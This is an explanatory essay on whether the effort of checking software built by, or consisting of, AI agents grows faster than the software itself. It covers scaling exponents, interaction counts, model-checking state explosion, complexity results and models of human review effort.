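# Does verification effort grow faster than system complexity in agentic software?

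## What the question asks and how an answer could be measured

Software verification means checking that a program meets its specification, which is a statement of what the program must and must not do. AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor or a browser to pursue a task over many steps, now write much of the world's new code, and engineers disagree about how this affects the effort needed to check it. Some think that effort grows faster than the system being checked. Others think it grows in proportion to the system, or that modular design and automatic checks make it grow more slowly.

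Suppose a team's ten coding agents produce 80 pull requests a week, and its engineers spend 40 hours a week checking them, or half an hour each. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review before it is merged into the main version. This rate is realistic. AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck* reports that A Place for Mom, an American company, built its Grace platform with agents from the start and produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months, of which it merged 2,822. The team now plans to run twenty agents. If checking time doubles, the engineers will need 80 hours a week. If it more than doubles, each new agent takes more time to check than the one before, and at some point another agent is not worth running.

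Human teams offer a rough parallel. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), an analysis of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, estimates that doubling a development team cuts average output per member by 22% to 30%, so twice the people produce only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as much. This estimate covers only the output of human teams, so a separate estimate of checking effort is still needed.

"Agentic software" also has two senses. In agent-built software, agents write most of the code, but the product may be an ordinary payroll program with no AI in it. Doubling the number of agents produces more code in less time. In a multi-agent system, the product consists of several agents that run at once and exchange messages or share resources. For example, one might take customers' orders while another sets prices. Doubling the number of agents makes the running system larger, and engineers have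 to check how the agents behave together. *Institutional AI* (2026) estimates that the effort of checking such agents pair by pair grows with the square of their number, while the effort of checking the rules they work under grows in proportion to their number. The team with 80 pull requests a week is making agent-built software, so a finding about its code reviews would not apply to a multi-agent system without a separate argument.

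### What checking consists of

Verification differs from validation, which checks that the specified system is the one its users need. Spice Factory's *Trust That Software Works* (2026), an essay from a software vendor, points out that either can fail without the other, and that an agent can write code and its tests, pass them all, and still have implemented the wrong rule. Suppose an invoicing program's specification requires tax on the full price, but the law taxes the discounted price. Code that follows the specification passes verification but fails validation, and further tests drawn from the same specification will not expose the mistake.

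The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a standard reference on software engineering, describes unit testing as testing each separable piece in isolation and integration testing as testing the interactions among pieces. Unit testing twenty components takes roughly twice as much work as unit testing ten. Effort is more likely to grow faster than complexity in integration testing, because some faults appear only when two or more components or conditions combine.

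In code review, a person, or increasingly another agent, reads the pull request, asks questions, may block the change until its author answers them, and then approves or rejects it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists purposes of review besides catching faults, including spreading knowledge within a team, training newcomers and governance, so review time can include work other than verification.

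### The scaling exponent

The usual way to express growth of this kind is a power law:

effort = a × size^b

The constant a is the effort for a system of size one. The scaling exponent b sets how quickly effort rises as the system grows. Growth is linear when b equals 1, superlinear when b is above 1 and sublinear when b is below 1.

| b | Effort when size doubles | Effort when size grows tenfold | Effort per unit of size after tenfold growth |
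|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.9 times | 7.9 times | 0.8 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times | about 16 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 10 times |

If the team's checking follows the number of agents, doubling the agents raises it from 40 hours to 80 at b = 1, about 92 at b = 1.2 and 160 at b = 2. The difference between 80 and 92 could easily be hidden by normal variation in one team's timesheets, but it matters because it widens as the system grows. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), a handbook for estimating software costs, uses the same form of equation for all the effort of developing a program, including checking. In its example, a program of 100,000 lines takes 194 person-months at an exponent of 0.91 and 832 at 1.226, about four times as many. For a million lines, the same formula gives roughly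 1,600 and 14,000, nearly nine times as many.

Verification can take a lot of effort without having a high exponent. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that AI-generated changes draw 1.92 times as many blocking review threads (comments that the author must resolve before submitting the change) as human-written ones. That difference corresponds to a larger coefficient, a. If every agent-written change needed 1.92 times the attention, a team would spend nearly twice the effort on checking from the first day, but doubling the number of changes would still only double that effort.

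ThinkNimble Research's *Verification Complexity*, a working note, claims that the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of interconnected components, and that good architecture can defer this barrier but never remove it. Exponential growth eventually outpaces any power law, so no single value of b can describe it. If each added component raised the effort by 10%, going from 10 components to 100 would multiply the effort by more than 5,000, compared with 100 at b = 2. People often write "exponentially" when they mean "faster than in proportion", but the two kinds of growth would call for very different plans.

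### Estimating b from data

Taking logarithms turns the power law into the equation of a straight line:

log(effort) = log(a) + b × log(size)

An analyst can therefore estimate b by plotting the logarithm of checking effort against the logarithm of size for many systems and fitting a line, whose slope is b. A larger a raises the line without changing its slope, and an exponential trend appears as an upward curve. For example, if 10,000 lines of code took 100 hours to check and 100,000 lines took 1,600, the base-ten logarithm rises by 1 for size and by about 1.2 for effort, so b is about 1.2.

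Two points are too few to establish the exponent, and even a large data set can mislead. Researchers who study cities have met this problem, since they use the same equation to relate patents or income to population. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, fitted five statistical models to 15 sets of city data and found that the conclusion about b often depended on what the model assumed about the scatter around the line. For cinema attendance in European cities, the ordinary fit gave an exponent of 1.46, while a model that let the scatter vary with city size gave 1.00. They also cite work on carbon emissions in which the exponent was above or below 1 depending on whether the researchers drew the boundary at the city or at the metropolitan area. Software measurements also depend on where the boundary is drawn, since an analyst may or may not count the outside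 libraries that a program relies on.

Leitão and colleagues also point out that the ordinary method has to drop every case where the measured quantity is zero, because zero has no logarithm. This is a serious problem for software, where those cases are the changes that nobody checked. In the public GitHub projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, more than half of the merged pull requests by agents had no human review in mid-2025, but only about 14% had none by early 2026. An analyst who fitted a line to human review effort per pull request would have dropped more than half the data in the first period and about a seventh in the second, and might have mistaken the difference for a change in b.

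The answer also depends on whether the data points are many systems on one date or one system over time. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) distinguishes the two exponents and finds that the cross-sectional one does not predict how cities grow over time. A team about to double its agents needs the exponent for a single growing codebase. Comparing a hundred companies' codebases would mix in every other difference between large and small companies.

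The clearest warning that a scaling result can depend on the method used comes from studies of open-source software. Two research groups used log-log fits to test whether a team's output grows faster or slower than its size. *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (2014), from Didier Sornette's group, read an exponent of about 1.5 off its plot, which would mean that doubling a team multiplies its output by 2.8. A group around Ingo Scholtes found diminishing returns in every project it examined. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, then applied both methods to largely the same projects from Sornette's sample. Output grew faster than team size in 147 of 148 projects by Sornette's method, but slower in 130 of 159 by Scholtes's.

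The choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement. Sornette's procedure discarded slopes that were not statistically significant, which tends to remove those near zero and so raises the average. Scholtes's procedure included the first days of each project, when a small team often uploads a large body of older code, and so made small teams look very productive. These findings don't concern verification effort, but they show that a slope can come out above or below 1 for reasons unrelated to how software grows. An exponent of 1.1 or 0.9 from a single method therefore deserves little trust.

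### What to count as size and as effort

"System complexity" in the question could mean lines of code, components, connections between components or the possible states of the running program, and the choice of measure alone can determine the answer. If every component is connected to every other, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. If checking each connection always takes an hour, effort grows linearly with connections, but b is close to 2 when complexity is measured in components. Effort would grow far more slowly than the number of possible states, because a program with n independent on-off settings has 2^n states. For a team deciding how much to build, components or lines of code are probably the more useful measure, since those are what the team adds when it adds a feature.

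Effort is just as hard to define. It may mean human hours, computation or the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer, and these can move in opposite directions. A Place for Mom sends its pull requests through a ten-stage pipeline of reviewing agents, which uses computation to try to save human hours. A team that did this could hold human effort flat while its computing bill rose faster than its code. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, combines automated test runs, reviewer time, security analysis, rework and the cost of failures that slip through into a single "verification tax". *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) counts the effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what the AI produced, and claims that this effort scales with product complexity, but gives no exponent. Both totals are reasonable for a manager to track, but they include repair, which depends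 on how many mistakes the code's author made as well as on how hard they were to find.

Even counting human reviews means deciding what qualifies as one. When a developer asks an agent for a change and then reads the result, that reading could be classed as an independent review or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests receive more or less independent review than human ones.

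### Fixed assurance and affordable checking

Interpreting these measurements requires knowing what the checking was supposed to achieve. Under fixed assurance, a team sets a standard, for instance that no more than one change in a hundred may reach users with a serious fault, and puts in as much effort as it takes to meet it. Under fixed effort, the team decides how much checking to do and accepts the resulting level of assurance. If the team with twenty agents still has only 40 hours a week for 160 pull requests, each gets fifteen minutes instead of thirty. Its recorded effort has not grown, so a log-log plot would show b = 0, and any growth in difficulty would instead appear as more faults reaching users.

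What teams can afford limits most real checking, at least partly. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* accepts that complete testing is not feasible for realistic software, and advises teams to weigh the cost of further testing against the cost and risk of the failures that may remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a formal model in which a task is economically unverifiable if checking it costs more than the verification budget, the most that anyone will pay for safety on a task. If real teams act like this, spending records will understate b, because the systems that are most expensive to check will be missing from the records or checked less than they need.

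High output is therefore weak evidence that checking has kept up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a press report that the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests a week with its Minions agents while keeping human review. The paper objects that readers can't tell from this figure how deep the review goes or whether it ever changed a verdict.

The standard can also rise. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 50.9% of the respondents who described how they review both human-written and AI-written code said they review AI-written pull requests more strictly. If a company moved from human to agent authors while its codebase grew, stricter review alone would raise the effort per change, and the company could easily mistakenly attribute the increase to the size of the codebase.

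### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about checking agents' work usually contain at least one of three claims. The first is that each unit of a system takes more effort to check as the system grows, at the same level of assurance. Total effort would then grow superlinearly, with an exponent b above 1. ThinkNimble Research asserts the strongest form of this claim.

The backlog claim is that checking falls behind because writing code now takes less effort. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reports that in Google's Office of the CTO the bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Spice Factory calls the gap between the code an organisation generates and the code it can vouch for "verification debt", and Bhati separates the rate at which candidate changes appear from the rate at which trustworthy ones reach users. All this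 can happen at b = 1 or below. If a team's output goes from 80 pull requests a week to 160 and its reviewers can still handle only 80, the backlog grows by 80 a week, though no single review has become harder. AAIF writes that generation now scales faster than verification. This sounds like a statement about exponents, and read literally it means that the checking people actually do grows more slowly than the code.

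The share claim is that checking takes up a larger part of the working day. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners worried that agents move people from coding, which many enjoy, to reviewing, which many do not. Suppose a feature once took eight hours to write and two to check, and an agent cuts the writing to one hour of human time. Checking rises from a fifth of the work to two thirds, even though it still takes two hours and the whole feature takes three hours instead of ten. The share can also stay constant when b is well above 1, if writing effort grows with size at the same rate.

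The team with twenty agents could tell the claims apart if it kept the right records. A growing queue would support the backlog claim, and timesheets would settle the share claim. For the unit-cost claim, the team would need the hours spent per change as the codebase grew, from a period in which the kind of change, the mix of human and agent authors, and the rate of faults reaching users all stayed roughly constant. The fault rate is the hardest of these to record because some faults take months to appear. Without it, steady hours per change could mean either that checking scales well or that the reviewers have started to skim.

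## The case that verification effort outruns complexity

The most pessimistic view of checking software is that each new component takes more effort to check than the one before, because it can interact with everything already in the system. ThinkNimble Research holds that the difficulty grows exponentially and expects AI to make the problem arrive sooner. It argues that as AI pushes the cost of writing code towards zero, verification becomes "the dominant constraint in software engineering". It holds that dividing systems into modules, adding tests and using proofs only delay this.

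Andriy Burkov, who writes textbooks on machine learning, made a similar point in a line that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog: "One agent is just software, two agents are an undebuggable mess." The second agent adds its own behaviour and every way the two can affect each other.

ThinkNimble leaves the full argument to a forthcoming essay, and its note mostly collects related sources. In one, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues that engineers could not write a specification for an artificial general intelligence, because nobody could say in advance what it should do in every situation. If Byrnes is right, such a system can't be verified at any size, so his argument isn't evidence about how verification effort grows. Another source describes a program of 108,000 lines on which agents worked over 283 sessions, with 34 specification documents and 19 specialised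 agents to keep the work consistent. ThinkNimble sees these measures as a way of holding the barrier back. That may be so, but one program at one size can't show how fast the effort grows. An analyst would also need to know how many documents the program required at 10,000 lines and at 50,000.

*Complexity is the ceiling*, an essay in The Next Web by an engineer who leads AI work at a legal-research company, gives a more concrete reason to expect growth. It uses computer scientist John Ousterhout's idea of "change amplification", in which one small change to a badly structured program forces edits in many other places. Agents write more code, so each change can require edits in more places, and the reviewer has more to understand before approving it. That would raise the exponent b. The essay also says that the work of understanding the system doubles because the agent and the engineer now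 both have to do it, but this would raise only the coefficient a.

The Computing Research Association's *Beyond Code* (2026) finds that teams of agents produce parts that don't fit together, and that code is generated faster than people can audit it. Mismatched parts would add to integration testing, though the report gives no rate. The second finding supports only the backlog claim.

### Counting the interactions

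These worries rest on simple arithmetic. A system of n components has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, because each component can pair with n − 1 others and each pair is counted once. Some faults occur only when three or more components interact. Each component is either in a group or out of it, so there are 2^n possible groups, or 2^n − n − 1 without the empty group and the n groups of one. If each component can be in any of ten states, such as "waiting for payment", the system has 10^n joint states.

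| Components | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Joint states, at ten states each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 | 10^5 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 10^10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | about 10^15 | 10^50 |

Going from 10 components to 50 multiplies the number of pairs by 27, which corresponds to a b of about 2. A computer could still probably test all 1,225 pairs in an afternoon. But the number of groups roughly doubles with every added component, so testing every group in a 50-component system at a thousandth of a second each would take about 36,000 years. At a billion joint states a second, a computer would check every joint state of the 10-component system in ten seconds but need more than 10^33 years for the 50-component system. Pairs grow too slowly to produce ThinkNimble's exponential growth, so it requires large groups or joint states to matter.

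Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) made the pair count familiar to programmers by applying it to people. Brooks wrote that if each part of a task needs separate coordination with every other part, three workers need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much. Meetings of three or four people to settle things jointly add to that effort. Brooks also connected team size to checking. In one example, a manager adds two people to a late task shared by three, so the team has to divide the work again into five parts, and system testing takes longer.

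Brooks's "if" matters a great deal. OS/360, the IBM operating system whose development Brooks had managed, had more than 1,000 people working on it at its peak. If each of them had needed ten minutes a week with every other, coordination alone would have filled 166 of the 168 hours in each person's week, so most pairs can't have coordinated directly. Brooks therefore favoured small teams in which one chief programmer does the design and the others support that person, so that few people have to agree. With components too, the pair count gives only the number of interactions that could exist, and someone still has to find out how many actually exist.

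Even when pairs of changes do matter, their effect may not show at first. Suppose a team spends half an hour reviewing each pull request, plus one minute checking each pair of pull requests for conflicts. With 10 pull requests a week, this takes just under six hours, most of it on the individual reviews, and doubling the number of pull requests gives a b of about 1.2. At 80 a week, the rate of the team with ten agents, checking the 3,160 pairs takes longer than the individual reviews, and the total is 93 hours. At 160 it is 292 hours, and b has risen to about 1.7. A team that measured this exponent while it was small would underestimate how fast its verification effort would later grow. This is the most plausible form of ThinkNimble's claim that a team can defer the barrier, although the growth here is only quadratic.

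### Model checking and state explosion

Joint states matter most in model checking, where a program searches a description of a system for any way to break a stated rule. In *Model Checking*, Ed Clarke recalls proposing the method in the early 1980s with two graduate students, while Joseph Sifakis and a student in Grenoble independently developed a similar technique.

For example, a multi-agent system might have one agent that takes customers' orders and another that sets the price. The engineer first describes each agent's states. The order agent is idle, holds a €10 quote or holds a €12 quote, and the pricing agent has set the price at €10 or €12. The checker combines these into 3 × 2 = 6 joint states and works out which steps lead from one to another. The engineer then writes a rule in temporal logic, a notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. Here the rule is that the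 order agent never confirms an order at a quote that differs from the current price.

The checker starts with an idle order agent and a price of €10, then follows every possible step until it finds a violation or has covered every reachable joint state. Here it finds a violation in which the order agent reads €10, the pricing agent changes the price to €12, and the order agent confirms at €10. The checker reports this sequence as a counterexample, which helps the engineer repair the fault. An engineer who checked each agent separately could easily miss it, because each agent's steps look correct on their own.

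If the price can take any of 1,000 values, the order agent has 1,001 states, the pricing agent has 1,000, and together they have about a million. Adding ten more agents with three states each multiplies that by 59,049, to about 59 billion. Researchers call this state explosion. Clarke writes that it can occur in systems with many processes or complex data, and that in the worst case it is inevitable. *State explosion*, a set of lecture slides by Tripakis (2019), ranks it as the number one problem in formal verification. Ten one-bit memory cells have 1,024 joint states, which a modern checker can handle easily, while the smallest cache in one core of an ordinary processor has about 2^512,000, a number with some 154,000 digits. Multi-agent systems have the same difficulty. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025) write in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*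 that models of real systems are too large for a computer to generate, let alone check.

Yet the number of states is a poor guide to the work of checking them. Berezin, Campos and Clarke report in *Compositional Reasoning in Model Checking* (1998) that engineers could by then verify some systems with as many as 10^120 states, far more than the 10^50 in the table above. The method, symbolic model checking, represents whole sets of states with compact logical formulas instead of listing the states one by one. For example, a system of 400 on-off variables has more than 10^120 states, and the formula "variable 1 is on" represents half of them. Engineers used the method on parts of two standards for connecting computer hardware, on a robotics system and on an aircraft controller.

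Its success depends on the system's structure. Berezin and colleagues observe that systems often have locality, meaning that most components depend on only a few variables, and the checker can use this to keep its formulas small. In unfavourable cases, the formulas still grow exponentially. Two systems with the same number of components, and even the same number of states, can therefore need vastly different amounts of computation.

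### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity classes group problems by how much time or memory their hardest cases need as the input grows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agents built on large language models, lists the classes that apply to one agent and to several. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a notation for describing what a group of agents can achieve regardless of what others do, and ATL\* is a more expressive version.

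| What the checker has to decide | Worst-case cost | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Whether one agent obeys a rule, given a list of its states | Polynomial time | Time grows as a fixed power of the length of the list |
| Whether several agents running together obey a rule, given a description of each | PSPACE-complete | Memory grows only polynomially, but the known general methods can take exponential time |
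| What a team can force, in ATL, when every agent sees everything | Polynomial time | Manageable, once someone has listed all the joint states |
| The same, in ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete | Time can grow as 2^(2^n): 256 steps at n = 3, over four billion at n = 5 |
| What a team can force, in ATL, when agents see only part of the situation and remember everything they have seen | Undecidable | No algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs |

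Dantas and colleagues conclude that going from one agent to several changes the class of the problem as well as its size. Part of that change comes from how they measure size. The polynomial result for one agent is relative to the length of a list of all its states, while the PSPACE result is relative to the length of separate descriptions of the agents, which can be exponentially shorter than a list of their joint states.

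The survey takes the PSPACE result from Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (2000), *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*. They note that for CTL, a widely used temporal logic, checking takes time proportional to the size of the fully written-out model. They also contributed an encouraging result for programs with several processes, showing that a checker needs only memory polynomial in the length of the program's description and never has to store the exponentially larger expanded model.

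A single agent can have the same problem. If its description has 50 independent on-off settings, it has about 10^15 states, and a checker that starts from the description faces the same state explosion as one that starts from 50 small agents. The theory supports the general point that a system with a short description can have an enormous number of behaviours, but not the sharp line between one agent and two that Burkov's remark suggests.

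Undecidability sounds more final, and Dantas and colleagues regard it as the realistic case because agents built on language models can't observe each other's internal reasoning. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) prove the result in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* by turning any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a game among three agents. Two of them try to keep the game out of an error state forever. Each sees only part of the situation, so it has to act identically in any two histories that look the same to it. The proof uses this constraint to make the two agents reproduce the machine's computation step by step. They can avoid the error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts, so none can decide in general whether such a team has a winning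 strategy.

The construction never needs more than three agents, and the general problem is already undecidable at three. The result therefore gives no reason to expect fifty agents to be harder to check than three. Undecidability is a threshold, so it can't be used to estimate the exponent b.

The threshold also depends on conditions that a designer can sometimes change. In *Decidability results for ATL\* with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) review cases in which the problem becomes decidable again, namely when agents have no memory or bounded memory, or when all members of a team share the same information. They add cases in which the agents form a hierarchy, each seeing at least as much as those below it. Software agents run on computers with finite storage, so bounded memory describes them better than unlimited recall does, although the bound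 may be too large to help in practice. A hierarchy is harder to arrange. If two workers each have private information, neither sees everything the other sees, so adding a coordinating agent that reads every message is not enough.

Engineers also rarely face the undecidable problem, which is to determine whether a team has any strategy that guarantees a result. That matters when designing agents, but an engineer with a finished system needs to know whether its particular agents can ever break the specification. A model checker can in principle determine this for any finite model, though it may take a long time. Building a finite model that accurately represents a language model's behaviour is also hard, and a proof about an inaccurate model gives false assurance.

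Verification effort also grows with the length of the task. Dantas and colleagues report that current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while tasks in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, take more than 100. The number of states grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so a method that works for 30 actions may fail well before 100. A monitor that tests each action just before the agent takes it avoids this exponential growth, because the effort per action stays the same however long the plan is. But it gives a weaker guarantee, since it doesn't show whether later actions will be safe. How fast verification effort grows therefore depends on which guarantee the team wants.

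### From a worst case to a prediction

All these classes describe the worst case for a method that must be right about every system. They don't measure the average effort needed to check the systems engineers build, and engineers can choose designs that are easy to check. Clarke calls state explosion inevitable in the worst case, but also describes considerable progress on kinds of systems that often occur in practice.

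The interaction counts have a similar weakness, because most possible interactions may never matter. Modular design tries to limit how many others each component connects to. If that limit is four, 50 components have at most 100 connections instead of 1,225, and the maximum grows only in proportion to the number of components. The count of larger groups matters only if real faults often require many conditions at once, which would have to be checked against fault records.

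It is hard to believe that verification effort literally grows in proportion to the number of groups of components. A team that needed one hour to check ten components would need about 1,000 hours for twenty, and programs with far more than twenty components are common. A defender of the pessimistic view could fairly reply that nobody has checked those programs to the standard in question, and that their users tolerate the remaining faults, so the existence of large working programs doesn't settle the question.

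ThinkNimble's claim is hard to test as it stands. If good architecture can always defer the barrier, then any large system that remains practical to check just hasn't reached it yet. The claim would become testable if ThinkNimble gave a size or growth rate at which a well-structured system should become impractical to check.

The most direct evidence would come from following one system as it grew from 5 components to 50 while the rate of faults reaching users stayed the same. Checking the larger version should take ten times as many hours if effort is proportional to the number of components, and about 120 times as many if it is proportional to the number of pairs of components.

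Researchers could also record how many existing components reviewers have to consider each time the team adds a new one. If that number levelled off at about four, the argument from pairs would fail for that system. If it kept rising despite careful modular design, ThinkNimble would have good evidence that architecture only delays the problem. Supporting a claim of exponential growth would require further evidence, such as a rising share of faults that involve three or more components.

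For multi-agent systems, one easy part of the test is to add agents one at a time to the same model and measure how much time and memory the checker uses. Dantas and colleagues found no such measurement for composed agents among the 38 studies they reviewed. The two studies that verified several agents first merged them into a single state machine.

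## The case that human effort stays proportional to the work

An engineer who gives a task to an AI agent still has to explain what to build, review the result and fix any mistakes. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that this effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, and that better agents reduce the effort without changing how it grows.

Liang treats a task as a sequence of E small decisions, such as what an invoice should show when the customer has no postal address. Some decisions are routine, meaning the agent can predict what the person wants. The rest are novel, and ν (nu) is their share of the total. Novelty depends on what the agent knows, so even if everyone at a company knows whether a refund includes the delivery charge, that decision may be novel to the company's agent.

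Human effort H has four parts:

H = H_spec + H_verify + H_correct + H_decompose

Specification means telling the agent what to do. The person has to settle every novel decision, which takes νE units of effort if each decision takes one unit. Liang assumes that a meaningful check has to inspect at least a fixed fraction of the output, so verification takes at least c_v × E units.

For correction, Liang models the agent's work as a path that strays from the intended one by a small random amount at each step. These errors partly cancel, so the typical distance after n steps is σ√n, where σ is the typical error in one step. To keep the distance below a tolerance δ, the person has to correct the agent about every δ²/σ² steps, or every 100 steps if σ is a tenth of δ. This interval doesn't depend on the task's length, so the number of corrections is proportional to E. Liang also assumes, without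 deriving it, that decomposition (splitting the task into pieces an agent can handle) takes a fixed amount of effort per decision.

Adding the four parts gives:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

This is a power law with b = 1 and the bracket as the coefficient a. A better agent needs fewer instructions, less checking and fewer corrections, which shrinks the bracket. If it shrinks from 1 to 0.1, one engineer can direct ten times as much work, but b stays at 1. Liang concludes that human effort is proportional to the task unless all four terms reach zero. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping", because the model assumes that each decision costs about the same and that a constant share of decisions is novel.

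Liang argues that ν stays above zero because people discover many of their preferences only when they see a result. A client might give an agent $10,000 and ask for an app that earns $100,000 a year. If the client would accept any such app, one sentence specifies the whole project, however large. But most clients would object to an app that is legally doubtful or collapses after six months, and a larger project gives them more to object to.

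### Amdahl's law

Liang patterned the model on Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. It limits how much extra processors can speed up a program when some of the work has to happen in sequence. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among s processors, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

When 90% of a program's work can be shared among processors, ten processors make it 5.3 times as fast and a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. In Liang's version, agents take the place of processors and the novel decisions are the part that can't be shared.

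The law leads to linear growth only if the sequential part is a fixed share of the job. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people often use larger machines for larger problems, in which the sequential part may hardly grow. The same could be true of software. If a team agrees on a format for its first report, the next forty reports may need few new decisions. ν would then fall as E grew, and human effort would grow more slowly than the task.

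*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of agents that wrote code together. Tasks with many sequential dependencies gained almost nothing from extra agents, and even highly parallel tasks sped up less than the law allows. These results support the idea of a ceiling on speed, but they aren't evidence for Liang's exponent, because the experiment measured how long the agents took, not how long people spent directing them.

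### Liang's simulation

Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs at each size. A novel decision takes one unit of effort to specify, every decision takes a small fixed amount to verify, and each error the agent misses takes two units to correct.

| Configuration | Novel share | Agent's success on routine and novel decisions | Human effort per decision at E = 5,000 | Fitted exponent |
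|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 95%, 30% | 0.377 | 0.999 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 95%, 30% | 0.841 | 1.004 |
| High novelty | 80% | 95%, 30% | 1.990 | 1.002 |
| High capability | 30% | 99%, 70% | 0.360 | 1.004 |

The exponents follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real projects. The program assigns the same average effort to every decision, so total effort has to be proportional to the number of decisions. Simple arithmetic gives the same results. At medium novelty, the effort per decision is 0.30 for specification, 0.05 for verification and 0.49 for correction, or 0.84 in all. Liang acknowledges that the simulations don't prove the model.

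The model's breakdown of human effort is more informative than its exponents. Verification makes up only 6% of human effort at medium novelty, and specification accounts for 0.30 of the 0.36 units in the high-capability case. Liang chose these values rather than measuring them, but they show that total effort could stay linear even if checking took no time. The model is therefore a stronger argument about the effort of instructing agents than about verifying their work.

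### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without an error. A person can limit the damage by checking the work often enough that each stretch between checks has at least an 80% chance of being error-free.

| Reliability per step | Chance of 100 steps without an error | Steps between checks | Checks in 10,000 steps |
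|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 4 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 37% | 22 | about 455 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 | about 45 |

Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of checks in every row. Liang writes that the frequency of checks falls only logarithmically as agents improve, but under the same formula it falls tenfold each time the error rate does. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point more optimistically, arguing that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly lengthens the tasks a model can complete. The number of checks per step can therefore fall quickly even if total checks still grow in proportion to the number of steps.

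A person could also let the agent work for longer and check only the end result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm in which AI carries out a chain of steps, a person checks the last one, and the AI repeats the whole chain if it failed. If each step succeeds with probability q and a check takes time t, a chain of m steps takes t/q^m of human time on average. At 99% reliability, a 100-step chain needs an average of 2.7 checks, but a 1,000-step chain needs about 23,000. A firm with a long task would therefore do better to split it. If all steps are alike, splitting it into chains of about 100 steps takes the least human time however long the task is, so human effort again grows in proportion to the task.

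Demirer and colleagues assume that checking the last step of a chain takes no more time when the chain has more steps. This may hold for a report that a reader can judge on its own, but a code reviewer usually has more to read when the agent has done more.

Both calculations also assume that a check never misses an error. If reviewers miss a fixed share of errors, a task twice as long has twice as many undetected errors. A team that wants the same chance of a faultless system then has to check each step more carefully. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) calculates how much computation this takes when a language model answers each step repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. With a 1% error rate, the paper's formula gives a required lead of two votes for 1,000 steps and four for a million, for a 90% chance of completing the whole task correctly. The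 task becomes 1,000 times longer and needs about 2,000 times as many votes, so b is about 1.1. Keeping the same chance of a faultless system can therefore raise the exponent slightly above 1 even when errors are independent.

Real errors may not be independent or equally likely at every step. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's chance of failing stays constant throughout a task. He has since dropped this idea, and his *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* says the chance probably falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual data, success rates on tasks of different lengths, can't establish that the chance falls. If some tasks are easy throughout and others hard throughout, the long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones. The failure rate will then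 seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

The exponent depends more on whether the same step becomes riskier in a longer task. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested and found lower average accuracy on the shared first steps each time. The longer input lists in the longer tasks seemed to explain the largest part of the effect. If something similar happened in software, people would need to check more often as projects grew. For example, if doubling a task raised the error rate per step from 1% to 1.2%, the number of checks would rise by a factor of about 2.4, giving an exponent b of about 1.3.

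*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports mixed results on longer agent tasks. The model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%, so its errors compounded faster than expected. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while a rough version of the same calculation predicts about 34%, so errors compounded more slowly than expected for the group.

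### Assumptions that change the exponent

Automatic checks are the most direct way to make verification effort grow more slowly than linearly. Liang accepts that tests or formal proofs could stop human verification effort (H_verify) from growing with the task, putting its exponent close to zero, but sets aside how well such checkers work in practice. Total human effort would still grow linearly, because a failed check doesn't reveal which answer the person wanted.

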